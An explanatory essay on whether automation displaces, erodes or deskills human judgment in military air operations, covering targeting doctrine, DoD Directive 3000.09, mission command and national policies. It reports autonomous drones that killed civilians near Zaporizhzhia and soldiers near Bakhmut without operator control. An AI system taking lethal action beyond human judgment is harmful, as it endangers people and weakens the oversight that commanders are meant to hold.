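# Does automation displace the human judgment that military air operations need?

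## Human judgment and automation in an air operation

A military air operation uses aircraft, missiles and sensors for wartime tasks such as striking a target, defending an airfield or watching an enemy army. Much of the work consists of decisions. People choose what to attack, work out what an object on a screen is, weigh the danger to civilians, pick a weapon and give the order. Air forces have long given parts of this work to machines, and software now flies some aircraft, identifies targets, drafts battle plans and recommends strikes. Critics say this displaces or weakens the judgment, awareness and inventiveness that operations need. Defenders say it frees people for the important decisions, or that machines make some decisions better.

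Judgment means deciding what matters, and what to do, when rules and data do not settle it. It differs from tasks such as predicting how far a bomb will throw fragments or classifying a vehicle as a tank or a tractor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a case that shows the difference. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, an F-16 pilot who later became a brigadier general, was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The law of war and his rules of engagement (the orders that state when forces may shoot) allowed him to drop 500-pound bombs on those buildings. But no vehicles were exploding and nobody was dying, and the bombs would have wrecked the houses next door. He and his wingman held off, and a gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Software could have estimated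 the blast, but the estimate alone could not have determined whether to bomb. The story is a pilot's own memory of a choice that turned out well, so it illustrates what judgment is but is weak evidence of how often pilots exercise it.

### Displacement, erosion and skill loss

The complaint that machines are replacing human judgment conflates three claims. Displacement means the machine makes the decision. Erosion means a person still makes it, but with less thought or knowledge. Skill loss means people lose the ability to make it.

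A staff officer might estimate how many civilians a bomb would hurt and decide whether the strike should go ahead. If software calculates the figure and lets the strike proceed whenever the figure falls below a limit, the software has displaced her. If she still signs off on strikes but has stopped looking at the imagery because the figure is usually right, her judgment has eroded. If the network fails five years later and nobody in her unit can make the estimate by hand, the unit has lost a skill.

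Each of these can occur without the others, and they call for different remedies. Requiring an officer's signature prevents displacement, but it doesn't ensure that the officer reviews the decision before signing. A defender of automation can also accept that a machine has taken over a decision but deny that anyone is worse off, either because the decision never needed judgment or because the machine makes fewer mistakes.

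At the extreme, displacement and erosion of judgment are hard to tell apart, because someone who approves every recommendation without reading it decides in name only. A workable test for displacement is whether the action could have gone ahead without that person. If it could not, the person still holds the decision, even if they make it badly.

### Who decides what

Many people in different places exercise judgment in an air operation. In the American system, one officer, the air component commander, directs all the services' air forces in a theatre of war through a headquarters called the air operations centre. The U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024) describes the centre's posts. Strategists turn the commander's aims into guidance, which planners turn into a daily air tasking order specifying what each unit will fly and against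 what. A combat operations division then runs the day's order and changes it as events require, and the chief of combat operations approves the changes. When intelligence reports conflict about what a target is, the senior intelligence duty officer decides. Military lawyers work inside the centre's divisions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026).

Outside the headquarters, battle managers in radar aircraft such as the AWACS or at ground radar posts direct aircraft towards targets and threats. Pilots fly the aircraft and release weapons, some from a cockpit and some from a distant control station. A controller travelling with ground troops knows where friendly soldiers are and clears aircraft to attack near them.

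A senior air defence officer in the operations centre ranks incoming missiles by the danger they pose and shifts fighters and radars to meet them. The crews of missile batteries have to decide, sometimes in seconds, whether a radar track is hostile and whether to fire.

The Air Force deliberately spreads decisions in this way. Under mission command, its philosophy of command, a commander gives subordinates the purpose of an operation and leaves them to decide how to achieve it. Automating one person's decision may therefore leave someone else with more to decide.

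### A strike on a moving truck

Suppose an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, is circling over a valley. A flatbed truck pulls out of a wood with something long under a tarpaulin and heads for a town twenty minutes away. Friendly infantry hold a bridge on the same road.

The truck is not in the day's tasking order, so the operations centre handles it through what the U.S. Air Force calls dynamic targeting. The November 2021 edition of *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Air Force released a revision on 1 May 2026. According to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the revision adds requirements on limiting civilian harm and stresses that dynamic targeting is a process, not a type of mission.

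**Find.** The commander made the first judgment before the truck appeared, deciding that mobile rocket launchers mattered and that this valley was the place to look for them. Software can now do much of the looking. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes models that recognise weapons, soldiers and vehicles in live sensor feeds. Such a model might flag the truck before anyone in the crew noticed it, but someone would still have to decide whether the truck deserved a closer look.

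In the fix stage, the centre must establish what the truck is and exactly where it is. American doctrine identifies an object at three levels: whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type it is; and, where possible, what its operators intend. Software can compare the shape under the tarpaulin with images of launchers and match the truck's position with intercepted radio signals. Intent is harder to establish because nobody can observe it directly. The long object may be a rocket or a drainpipe, and an officer has to decide how much doubt to accept.

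**Track.** Software can keep the camera on the truck as it moves. If the truck passes under a bridge and two trucks come out, the crew may have to identify the original again. Following the truck also takes the Reaper away from its previous task, perhaps guarding a patrol, and somebody must decide which task matters more.

The **target** step is often the longest because it includes the legal check, the estimate of civilian harm, the choice of weapon and the approval. Staff check the target against a no-strike list of protected sites, a list of restricted targets and the rules of engagement. The law of war also requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

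Some of this work is search, which software does well. Engineers at Palantir, a data company that supplies the Pentagon, showed Air & Space Forces Magazine a tool that looks for schools, hospitals and housing near a target. The user picks the distance and the lists. Because the no-strike list can be out of date, the company also offers AI that looks for signs of civilians in sources such as photographs and social media posts. A person confirms or rejects each detection. This is the vendor's own account, and a trade show demonstration does not establish how many civilians the tool would miss in a war.

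Suppose the search finds a row of houses by the road and produces an estimate that four people are at risk. Even if that prediction improves, someone must still judge whether stopping the truck justifies the risk to them. American doctrine once contained a preset number for expected civilian casualties, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the Pentagon removed in 2018, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Removed Non-Combatant Casualty Cut-Off Value From Doctrine in 2018*. Without such a number, more depends on the judgment of the officer who weighs the case. Specialist help has also become scarcer. The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection had about 40 staff in January 2025 and then lost roughly two thirds of them, according to the Department of War's *DoW 2025 CP CoE Annual Report* (2026).

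A target duty officer next proposes a weapon and ways to limit the damage, such as a delayed fuse or a restriction on the direction of attack. Software can calculate each weapon's effects and rank the options, which are called "courses of action". In June 2025, an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested an AI tool that gives dynamic targeting teams such recommendations in real time. The chief of the targeting cell compares the options and recommends one, and the chief of combat operations approves it or passes it up the chain of command.

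Militaries choose how high in the chain of command a strike must be approved. The U.S. Air Force advises commanders to give that authority to whoever has the best information and direct contact with the weapon's operators, and in some cases allows them to pass it to the aircrew. Certain sensitive targets, however, need approval from above the theatre's joint commander. Retired general David Deptula recalled that early in the war in Afghanistan, the four-star head of Central Command had to approve every bomb.

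**Engage.** The order reaches the Reaper's crew, perhaps through a battle manager or the controller with the infantry at the bridge. The crew confirm that it is still the same truck. Computers calculate when to release the missile, which then steers itself towards a laser spot that the sensor operator holds on the target. If a bus pulls alongside, the crew must decide at once whether to hold fire or, if the missile is already in the air, whether to move the spot to open ground.

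**Assess.** Analysts study what is left of the target, and software can compare images from before and after the strike. A burnt-out truck shows that the missile hit, but it does not show whether the strike served its purpose, whether it hurt anyone nearby or whether to attack again.

The same doctrine warns that acting quickly leaves less time to consider fuses and directions of attack and raises the risk to civilians and friendly troops. Commanders must weigh those risks against the risk of letting the truck escape. If software saves ten minutes, the officer could use them to think, or her superiors could come to expect the answer that much sooner.

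### Automation, autonomy and the loop

An automated system carries out a narrow, fixed task, as an autopilot does when it holds an altitude. An autonomous system chooses among actions to reach a goal in changing conditions. For example, software assigned to keep the truck in view might choose its own route around a storm. Most of the software in the example consists of decision-support systems, which gather information or recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. Wood and colleagues trace such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-written decision trees; developers now train many of them on data instead.

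A person is "in the loop" if the machine needs that person's approval for each action, "on the loop" if the person can veto an action, and "out of the loop" if the person can neither approve nor veto it. These terms mean little unless they refer to a specific action. An officer who picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it is in the loop for the choice of target but out of the loop for the last seconds of the missile's flight.

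American policy classifies weapons in a related way, by who selects the target. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), an autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one whose operator can stop an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find, identify and prioritise potential targets beforehand. A system can thus keep a person in the loop while software determines nearly everything that the person sees. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security essay on a pending update to the directive, complains that people routinely conflate these classes.

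None of them depends on whether anyone is aboard. The Reaper is uncrewed but remotely piloted. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper*, its basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member, who operates the sensors and weapons, with a mission coordinator when required. In the strike on the truck, they make much the same decisions as they would in a cockpit. Many F-16s have a pilot aboard but also a system that takes the controls and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

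The software that flagged the truck, searched for houses and ranked the weapons would have done the same work if the operations centre had sent an F-16. Distance may affect a remote crew's judgment, but that is a separate issue from automation and concerns cameras, data links and people. Distance and automation do occur together in collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that software flies alongside crewed fighters under a person's direction.

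### What would count as evidence

Evidence that automation has displaced human judgment must show where the decision was made. The useful records cover who had authority, what the machine could do without permission, and whether anyone made a choice after the machine produced its output and before the action. The evidence must also show whether the decision required judgment.

Cases in which the machine is wrong best show whether automation has eroded human judgment. A high rate of agreement between people and software does not show whether it has, because officers will agree with a good system 99 times in 100 whether or not they think hard. Researchers can compare how people decide with and without the machine's advice, and look for automation bias (following wrong advice, or failing to act because no warning came) and algorithm aversion (rejecting advice that is right). The comparison must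 be with real unaided people, who also hurry and make mistakes.

Skill loss appears only when an officer has to work without the automated system. If she then makes a sound estimate by hand, she had been using her skill too little but had not lost it. If she does worse than she once did, or worse than colleagues who kept practising, she has lost some of it. This matters because the Air Force requires its operations centres to keep backup procedures for when automated systems fail, and those procedures depend on people who can carry them out.

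No single source answers all of this. Doctrine and policy, including the Air Force's note on artificial intelligence, establish who should decide, but not what a tired crew does in practice. Some of the detail is also unavailable to outsiders because distribution of manuals such as ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which the American services share, is restricted. Philosophical and military arguments can expose a confusion or an unsupported premise, but they cannot show how often something happens. The history of earlier automation covers decades of real operations, but training, tactics and enemies changed along with the machines, so it rarely shows which change caused an outcome.

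Experiments isolate causes but are less realistic than actual operations. No lives are at stake, the participants may not be officers, and a one-hour session is a poor substitute for a six-month deployment. Studies of skill loss must run far longer, and those from airlines or hospitals apply to combat only to the extent that the tasks are similar. A flight test or a trial of planning software shows what a machine did under conditions the testers chose, and even a plan that expert graders rate highly has not been tested against an enemy.

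Accident investigators can use logs and witnesses to reconstruct a failure almost second by second. But they start only after something has gone wrong, so their reports don't show how often such failures happen or how many accidents automation prevented. Interviews with remote crews and studies of their work reveal more about ordinary practice, though crews may not notice what a camera has failed to show them. Wartime use has real stakes but the worst records. Governments classify the details, many of the people who speak about it have a side to defend, and nobody can rerun a campaign without the software to compare the results.

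## What doctrine and policy require of human judgment

American military doctrine is the services' agreed teaching on how to command and fight, and an officer may depart from it for good reason. The doctrine on command requires a great deal of human judgment, much of it from junior officers. Policy is binding on the people who build, buy and use weapons. American policy on autonomous weapons requires human judgment only over the use of force, and it leaves out much of the software that an air operations centre uses.

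### Mission command

Mission command goes back to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff, who thought war was too confused for detailed orders from the centre. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine *Mission Command* (2023) adapts his approach to air operations.

Air forces combine this with centralised command. Aircraft can strike anywhere in a theatre of war, so airmen have long argued that an airman should command all of them, instead of each ground commander having a few. For over 45 years the U.S. Air Force summed up its approach as "centralized control, decentralized execution", meaning that a headquarters assigned the missions and crews decided how to fly them. In 2021 the service changed the phrase to centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command,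 airpower evolution*.

The Mitchell Institute's *Applying Centralized Command, Distributed Control, and Decentralized Execution to Modern Air Operations* (2023) explains that the new wording distinguishes command from control, which the old wording did not. Command is a commander's authority over subordinates. Control is the work of managing and directing forces, which the air commander can now pass to scattered headquarters. The U.S. Air Force summary of basic doctrine in the April 2026 *Smart Book* still states that an airman should control airpower centrally.

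Both versions presuppose judgment at low levels, on the premise that the people closest to the fight make the best tactical decisions. When orders give a purpose but not a method, subordinates must also work out what the commander would want in situations nobody foresaw. The doctrine's term for this is disciplined initiative, meaning inventiveness when existing orders no longer fit.

One of its examples is Brad Webb, then a lieutenant colonel, who had seven special operations helicopters on the American east coast on 11 September 2001. For the next week his crews worked from a three-word order, "go help Americans". They flew rescue and medical teams into the ruins of the World Trade Center and the Pentagon without asking headquarters for more guidance. The crews had to judge which flights mattered most, because a rule could not have settled that for them.

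The doctrine's counter-examples concern commanders who kept decisions to themselves. In March 1994 French peacekeepers near Bihać in Bosnia came under artillery fire, and two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the request. The UN's special representative spent several hours seeking a political solution before he authorised an attack at midnight. Bad weather, communications trouble and difficulty reacquiring the targets then caused further delays, which led to the mission's cancellation.

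In December 1972 the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, planned most of the command's B-52 raids on North Vietnam. Its planners sent the bombers to Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude on successive attacks, and even set the angle at which they banked after releasing their bombs. The crews knew that these instructions contributed to losses, but headquarters would not listen. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 of the bombers.

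The Air Force picked these stories to teach a lesson, so they cannot show how often local judgment beats central direction. The B-52 raids do show that an organisation can displace its crews' judgment without automation. Software might also displace it if it carried a distant headquarters' plan into every cockpit, but it might support their judgment if it gave a cut-off squadron the means to plan for itself.

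The Air Force considers mission command unsuitable where consistency matters most, as in nuclear operations and certain cyber or space operations. Commanders may also keep decisions to themselves to reduce strategic risk or preserve scarce resources, or when subordinates lack the knowledge to decide.

The Air Force turned to mission command largely because it expects to lose its communications in a major war. It plans to spread aircraft across many bases, and under its doctrine those units should expect to lose contact with headquarters and keep operating. Skill loss therefore directly threatens this plan. According to the doctrine, airmen develop competence through education, training and experience, including practice in using their own initiative. A squadron that has relied on planning software for years may have had little of that practice when the network fails.

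### The Air Force's note on artificial intelligence

The service addressed AI separately in Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*, of April 2025. Its central idea is human-machine teaming, in which people and software share a task. It also says that decisions should involve more human judgment when a mistake could do more harm. On that principle, software might sort a night's imagery with little supervision, while a strike near houses would need an officer's full attention.

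However, somebody has to rate the risk first, and a task can look more harmless than it is. In the strike on the truck, the search for houses along the road seems clerical, but if the software misses a row of houses, the casualty estimate will be too low. The officer will then judge the strike using that estimate, even if she gives the decision her full attention.

The note also warns about decisions made faster than "human firewalls", the people whose job is to catch an error before it does damage, can check them. The warning concerns the erosion of human judgment as much as its displacement, because an officer may keep the authority to stop every strike but have no time to use it.

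Doctrine Note 25-1 is authoritative but not directive. Commanders should take it seriously, but they can depart from it without disobeying an order if they judge that circumstances call for something else. The binding rules are in Pentagon policy.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

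The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the United States told the United Nations that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level of human judgment depends on the setting. A gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles has seconds to fire at targets that are plainly weapons, while a drone hunting vehicles near a town has more time but can misidentify its target in far more ways. A single rule for both would probably be too loose for the drone or too slow for the gun, but without a definition, outsiders have little to measure compliance against.

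More specific requirements partly clarify the phrase. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The services must certify that operators are trained in the weapon's capabilities and in exercising judgment over the use of force. People who authorise or operate such weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

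These rules partly address both displacement and erosion, because an operator who understands a weapon's limits can better question it. They do not set a minimum time for deliberation or require operators to keep practicing without the automation.

New autonomous weapons generally require two senior reviews. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Several classes of weapon are exempt from the reviews, and the directive does not cover some systems at all.

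| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone software that ranks strike options for an officer | No, because it is not a weapon system | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone that chooses its own route | No | No |
| Homing missile that attacks a target an operator has selected | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Supervised system that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed base or ship | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | No |
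| Armed drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes, unless waived |

The first row matters most for an operations centre. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so most of the software used in the strike on the truck falls outside it. The directive covers target recognition software built into a weapon, even if the software only points out targets to an operator, but it probably doesn't cover the same recognition model when it's used at a headquarters to give an officer a list of suggested targets.

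The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, still apply to such software and require personnel to use appropriate judgment and care. The law of war covers any attack. It makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in reaching them, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. The directive's more concrete safeguards, on clear displays, realistic testing and operator training, apply only to weapons.

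CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, proposes closing this gap by defining an autonomous weapon as any agent able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software that commands one. The current definition depends on what a system does, so it arguably covers such command software already. But even the wider definition would cover only systems that displace human judgment. It would miss the erosion of judgment that occurs when a program only recommends targets and a person accepts nearly all of them.

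The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is also loose because it lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of a single target. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may now find and attack them one by one. If so, the drones could attack a lone tank beside a farmhouse without anyone having judged whether it belonged to the formation the operator chose.

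### Whether the directive keeps a human in the loop

In June 2026 an unnamed Pentagon official made a stronger claim about the directive than its text supports. The NOTUS report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop", and its definitions imply that an operator need not approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention after activation. The Pentagon would not need a procedure to approve such weapons if an operator had to approve each of their attacks. The directive does not even require the senior reviews for the supervised systems that defend bases and ships, whose operators are only "on the loop", meaning they can monitor and stop attacks but do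 not have to approve each one.

Michael Horowitz, who led the office responsible for the 2023 version, also told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

A charitable reading of the official's statement is that a human is in the loop when the weapon is activated, because somebody always decides to activate it. The official also said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which may describe current practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States fields offensive weapons that choose their own targets, though it also found no official statement ruling this out. But practice can change without a change to the directive. The directive itself guarantees that designers leave room for human judgment, and that top officials approve most weapons that don't need an operator's approval for each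 attack.

Sometimes only the rules of use require a human decision. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether it attacks. A commander or a government could drop that requirement without changing the aircraft.

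### The changes of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the policy.

The memorandum gives some clues to what a revised directive might contain. It orders faster adoption of AI and requires systems to be reliable, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That is closer to keeping a person on the loop than in the loop. The revision's stated aims are to respect the chain of command and to be consistent with the memorandum's broader policy on AI. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human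 judgment", but it does not tell the Pentagon to remove the phrase from the directive.

Targeting doctrine has also changed. On 25 June Bloomberg reported that new joint targeting doctrine, which all the American services share, envisaged AI that starts actions while people monitor it. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's site, dates the change to April and quotes the key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It concludes that the change ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger.

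That goes further than the phrase does, because an AI initiates an action whether it turns a camera towards a suspicious truck or launches a missile at it. Few people would object to an AI turning the camera. Joint doctrine also cannot approve a weapon, so an autonomous system that launched the missile would still need to satisfy the directive. Even so, the new wording describes people as supervising, where previously they approved. The official who told NOTUS that a human was always in the loop spoke two months after the reported change.

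The Air Force's revised targeting doctrine incorporates the joint publication's updates, including 50 revised definitions. The Air Force newsletter that announced it does not list AI among the main changes, though it does so among the additions to another publication, on countering weapons of mass destruction.

Senators have tried to put some requirements into law after reports of AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which had not reached the floor at the time, would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The second ban borrows the directive's standard and applies it to planning, where the directive is weakest. But the bill does not explain what the standard means in planning, so it is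 unclear whether an officer who reads a machine's plan for thirty seconds before signing would meet it.

The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. These reports could matter more than another general standard because they would give outsiders a record of what the weapons did. Horowitz, who has left government, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the directive's revision but that it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions to use force into law.

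The Pentagon is also creating a headquarters for autonomous warfare. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced it on 30 September as the military's twelfth combatant command. Combatant commands are the top-level headquarters that direct American forces in operations. A four-star officer will lead the new command, and its stated purpose is to address a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each service will add its own component command. DefenseScoop described an internal memo of 30 November that sets a goal for the command to start operating by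 1 October 2027.

A faster route for buying autonomous weapons does not by itself change who decides to use them. Under the current directive, combatant commanders must use autonomous weapons in line with their design, testing and approval. If a weapon is exempt from senior approval only for certain uses, commanders need that approval before using it for anything else. The new commander would have the same duties, and also a mandate to field autonomous weapons quickly.

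### British, Australian and Chinese positions

Britain's equivalent phrase is "appropriate human oversight". According to an essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, it comes from Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. "Oversight" sounds weaker than the "judgment" that the American directive requires for weapons, since a person can oversee a process without deciding anything in it. But the British publication covers AI across defence, so it also applies to the planning and recommendation software that the American directive leaves out.

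Australia set out its approach in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper described a system of control that runs from legal review and design through testing and training to the use of force and the evaluation afterwards. On this view, people make many of the necessary judgments long before an attack, and control does not depend entirely on any single approval. The essay on The Cove includes draft procedures for individual units because the Australian Army's formal doctrine does not yet include any.

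China's position leaves the most room for autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the same talks, China separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous but must stay under human control. It listed five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, hardly any real weapon would meet the definition, and a drone that chose its own targets would fall outside it if the drone had an off switch.

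Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported. They gave experts two years to draft the rules and left open whether they will be binding.

### Doctrine and practice

All of these documents are evidence of intent. They show what a government wants its forces to do, which officials must approve a weapon, and which systems were overlooked. They can settle a dispute about what the rules require, as with the claim about a human in the loop. Even as a record of intent they are incomplete, because the June memorandum also called for a classified annex.

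Doctrine and policy documents are poor evidence of practice. In the foreword to its doctrine on mission command, the Air Force concedes that recent decades "typified centralization at all levels", although its doctrine had favoured decentralised execution throughout. A reader who relied on the doctrine of those years would have thought that captains and majors were making decisions that generals often made. The Air Force adds that new doctrine will not change this unless training, organisation and equipment change too.

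The same caution applies to rules about machines. The directive requires training, displays and senior signatures. An inspector could confirm that these exist, but would not learn from them whether an officer with forty recommendations on her screen looked at the imagery behind each one.

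## The arguments for and against leaving decisions to people

Policies that require human judgment assume either that people decide some things better than machines do, or that people should decide them even if machines would do better. Test results could disprove the first assumption but not the second, which is moral. Many arguments on both sides mix the two.

### Situations nobody has seen before

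One argument for leaving decisions to people is that software that learns from past examples does badly in situations unlike any of them. War keeps producing such situations, partly because the enemy creates them on purpose. People can reason about things they have never met, so decisions in unfamiliar situations should stay with them.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) makes a similar argument from his own experience. In August 2009 he was leading an Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and the mistake left two Rangers wounded.

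Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make the decision to kill, because he thinks AI does not exercise judgment. A child crouching by a road in a war may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which from context and behaviour.

The story supports neither side, because a person with good information, trusted subordinates and full authority made a serious mistake, and no machine faced the same choice for comparison. Ramos also limits his claim to close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over the open ocean or in structured airspace, where little confuses a sensor. His argument therefore does not rule out software that shoots down an enemy bomber. It still applies to the air strike on the truck, because the people the missile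 might kill are on the ground.

The argument that people should decide because machines do badly in unfamiliar situations needs evidence that people do better there. It is not enough to show that machines do worse than in familiar situations, because people may too. A pilot's experience is also a collection of past examples, and a pilot who meets something new may mistake it for something familiar. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critics who object to autonomous weapons because they are not human, including those who say that machines can never obey the law of war without human understanding. The setting can also make a decision easy. In a particular battle, every enemy tank, submarine or fighter may be a lawful target, and Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, judge that existing AI can tell these from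 civilian objects.

### Intent, proportionality and politics

Another argument is that software can inform some decisions but cannot make them, because more data would not settle them. Classification puts an object into a category that somebody has already defined, but proportionality requires an officer to compare civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit. The political meaning of a strike also depends on what a government wants at the time.

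A Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows the difference. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, writes that the drones were beyond their operators' control and used AI to look for fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three civilians. Better navigation might have saved them, but a drone that flew perfectly would still have attacked the canisters, whether they served an army or the petrol station's customers. Moffett thinks treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime.

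Software can estimate from imagery the probability *p* that a truck carries rockets, but the imagery does not determine *V*, the value of stopping a real launcher, or *C*, the harm of destroying an innocent truck. On average, striking is better than holding fire only if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C* / (*V* + *C*). Suppose the software estimates *p* at 70 per cent. An officer who thinks destroying an innocent truck is four times as bad as letting a launcher through needs 80 per cent, so she holds fire. If she thinks the two are equally bad, perhaps because the launcher is minutes from a crowded town, she needs only 50 per cent, so she strikes. The law of war adds limits that this calculation leaves out.

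The argument applies less well to intent than to proportionality. Whether the driver plans to fire rockets is a hidden fact, and software can estimate hidden facts from behaviour, as people do. On proportionality, a defender of automation can answer that commanders could fix *V* and *C* in advance, and that software would then apply them more consistently than a dozen tired officers. That works only while those values remain right. If ceasefire talks open at noon, a strike that made sense an hour earlier could wreck them, and somebody has to notice that the old values no longer apply.

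### Surprise and the commander's quick insight

Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian military theorist, doubted that any set of rules could guide a commander throughout a campaign. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) opens with his remark that "talent and genius operate outside the rules". Clausewitz used the French term *coup d'œil*, or glance, for a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation quickly.

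Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, make two arguments for leaving decisions to people. The first is that commanders develop quick insight by practising it, so officers who defer to software will fail to acquire it or will lose it. The second is about what they call algorithmic monoculture. Surprise requires a plan that the enemy does not expect, and staffs that rely on the same models will tend to think alike. These staffs will also lack a colleague who notices what the models miss.

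Neither argument shows that people are inventive. Strategic Air Command's planners, who had no AI, sent their B-52s to Hanoi by the same route on successive attacks. Clausewitz was describing exceptional commanders, and historians tend to remember the ones whose insight proved right. Software has beaten human champions at Go, and a program that learns by playing against itself does not have to copy its opponents' habits.

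War is harder to practise than Go, however. Sparrow and Henschke accept that simulations still represent weapons, terrain and people too poorly for software to learn command from them. Researchers can measure whether AI makes plans more alike by comparing the range of plans that staffs produce with and without it.

### Someone must be answerable

If a strike kills the wrong people, someone should have to explain it and perhaps face punishment. A machine can do neither, so a person should make the decision. Ramos told his commander at once that the order to fire had been his decision and his responsibility. Frank Kendall, secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, agreed that machines cannot be held to account. "You don't enforce laws against machines, you enforce them against people," he said, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*.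 But he concluded that the task was to find ways to hold people responsible without limiting what AI could do.

Kendall's version is more careful, because a person can answer for a decision without making it. Commanders already answer for much of what their subordinates do. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to treat machines similarly and to hold someone further up the chain of command responsible.

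The person responsible for an autonomous attack may not be guilty of a crime. In 2024 ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). Somebody chose the area and launched the drones, so it is easy to find a responsible person. But criminal guilt usually depends on what a person intended or knew. If such drones killed a farmer nobody knew was there, the person who launched them might not have committed a crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants rules that cover more than individual intent.

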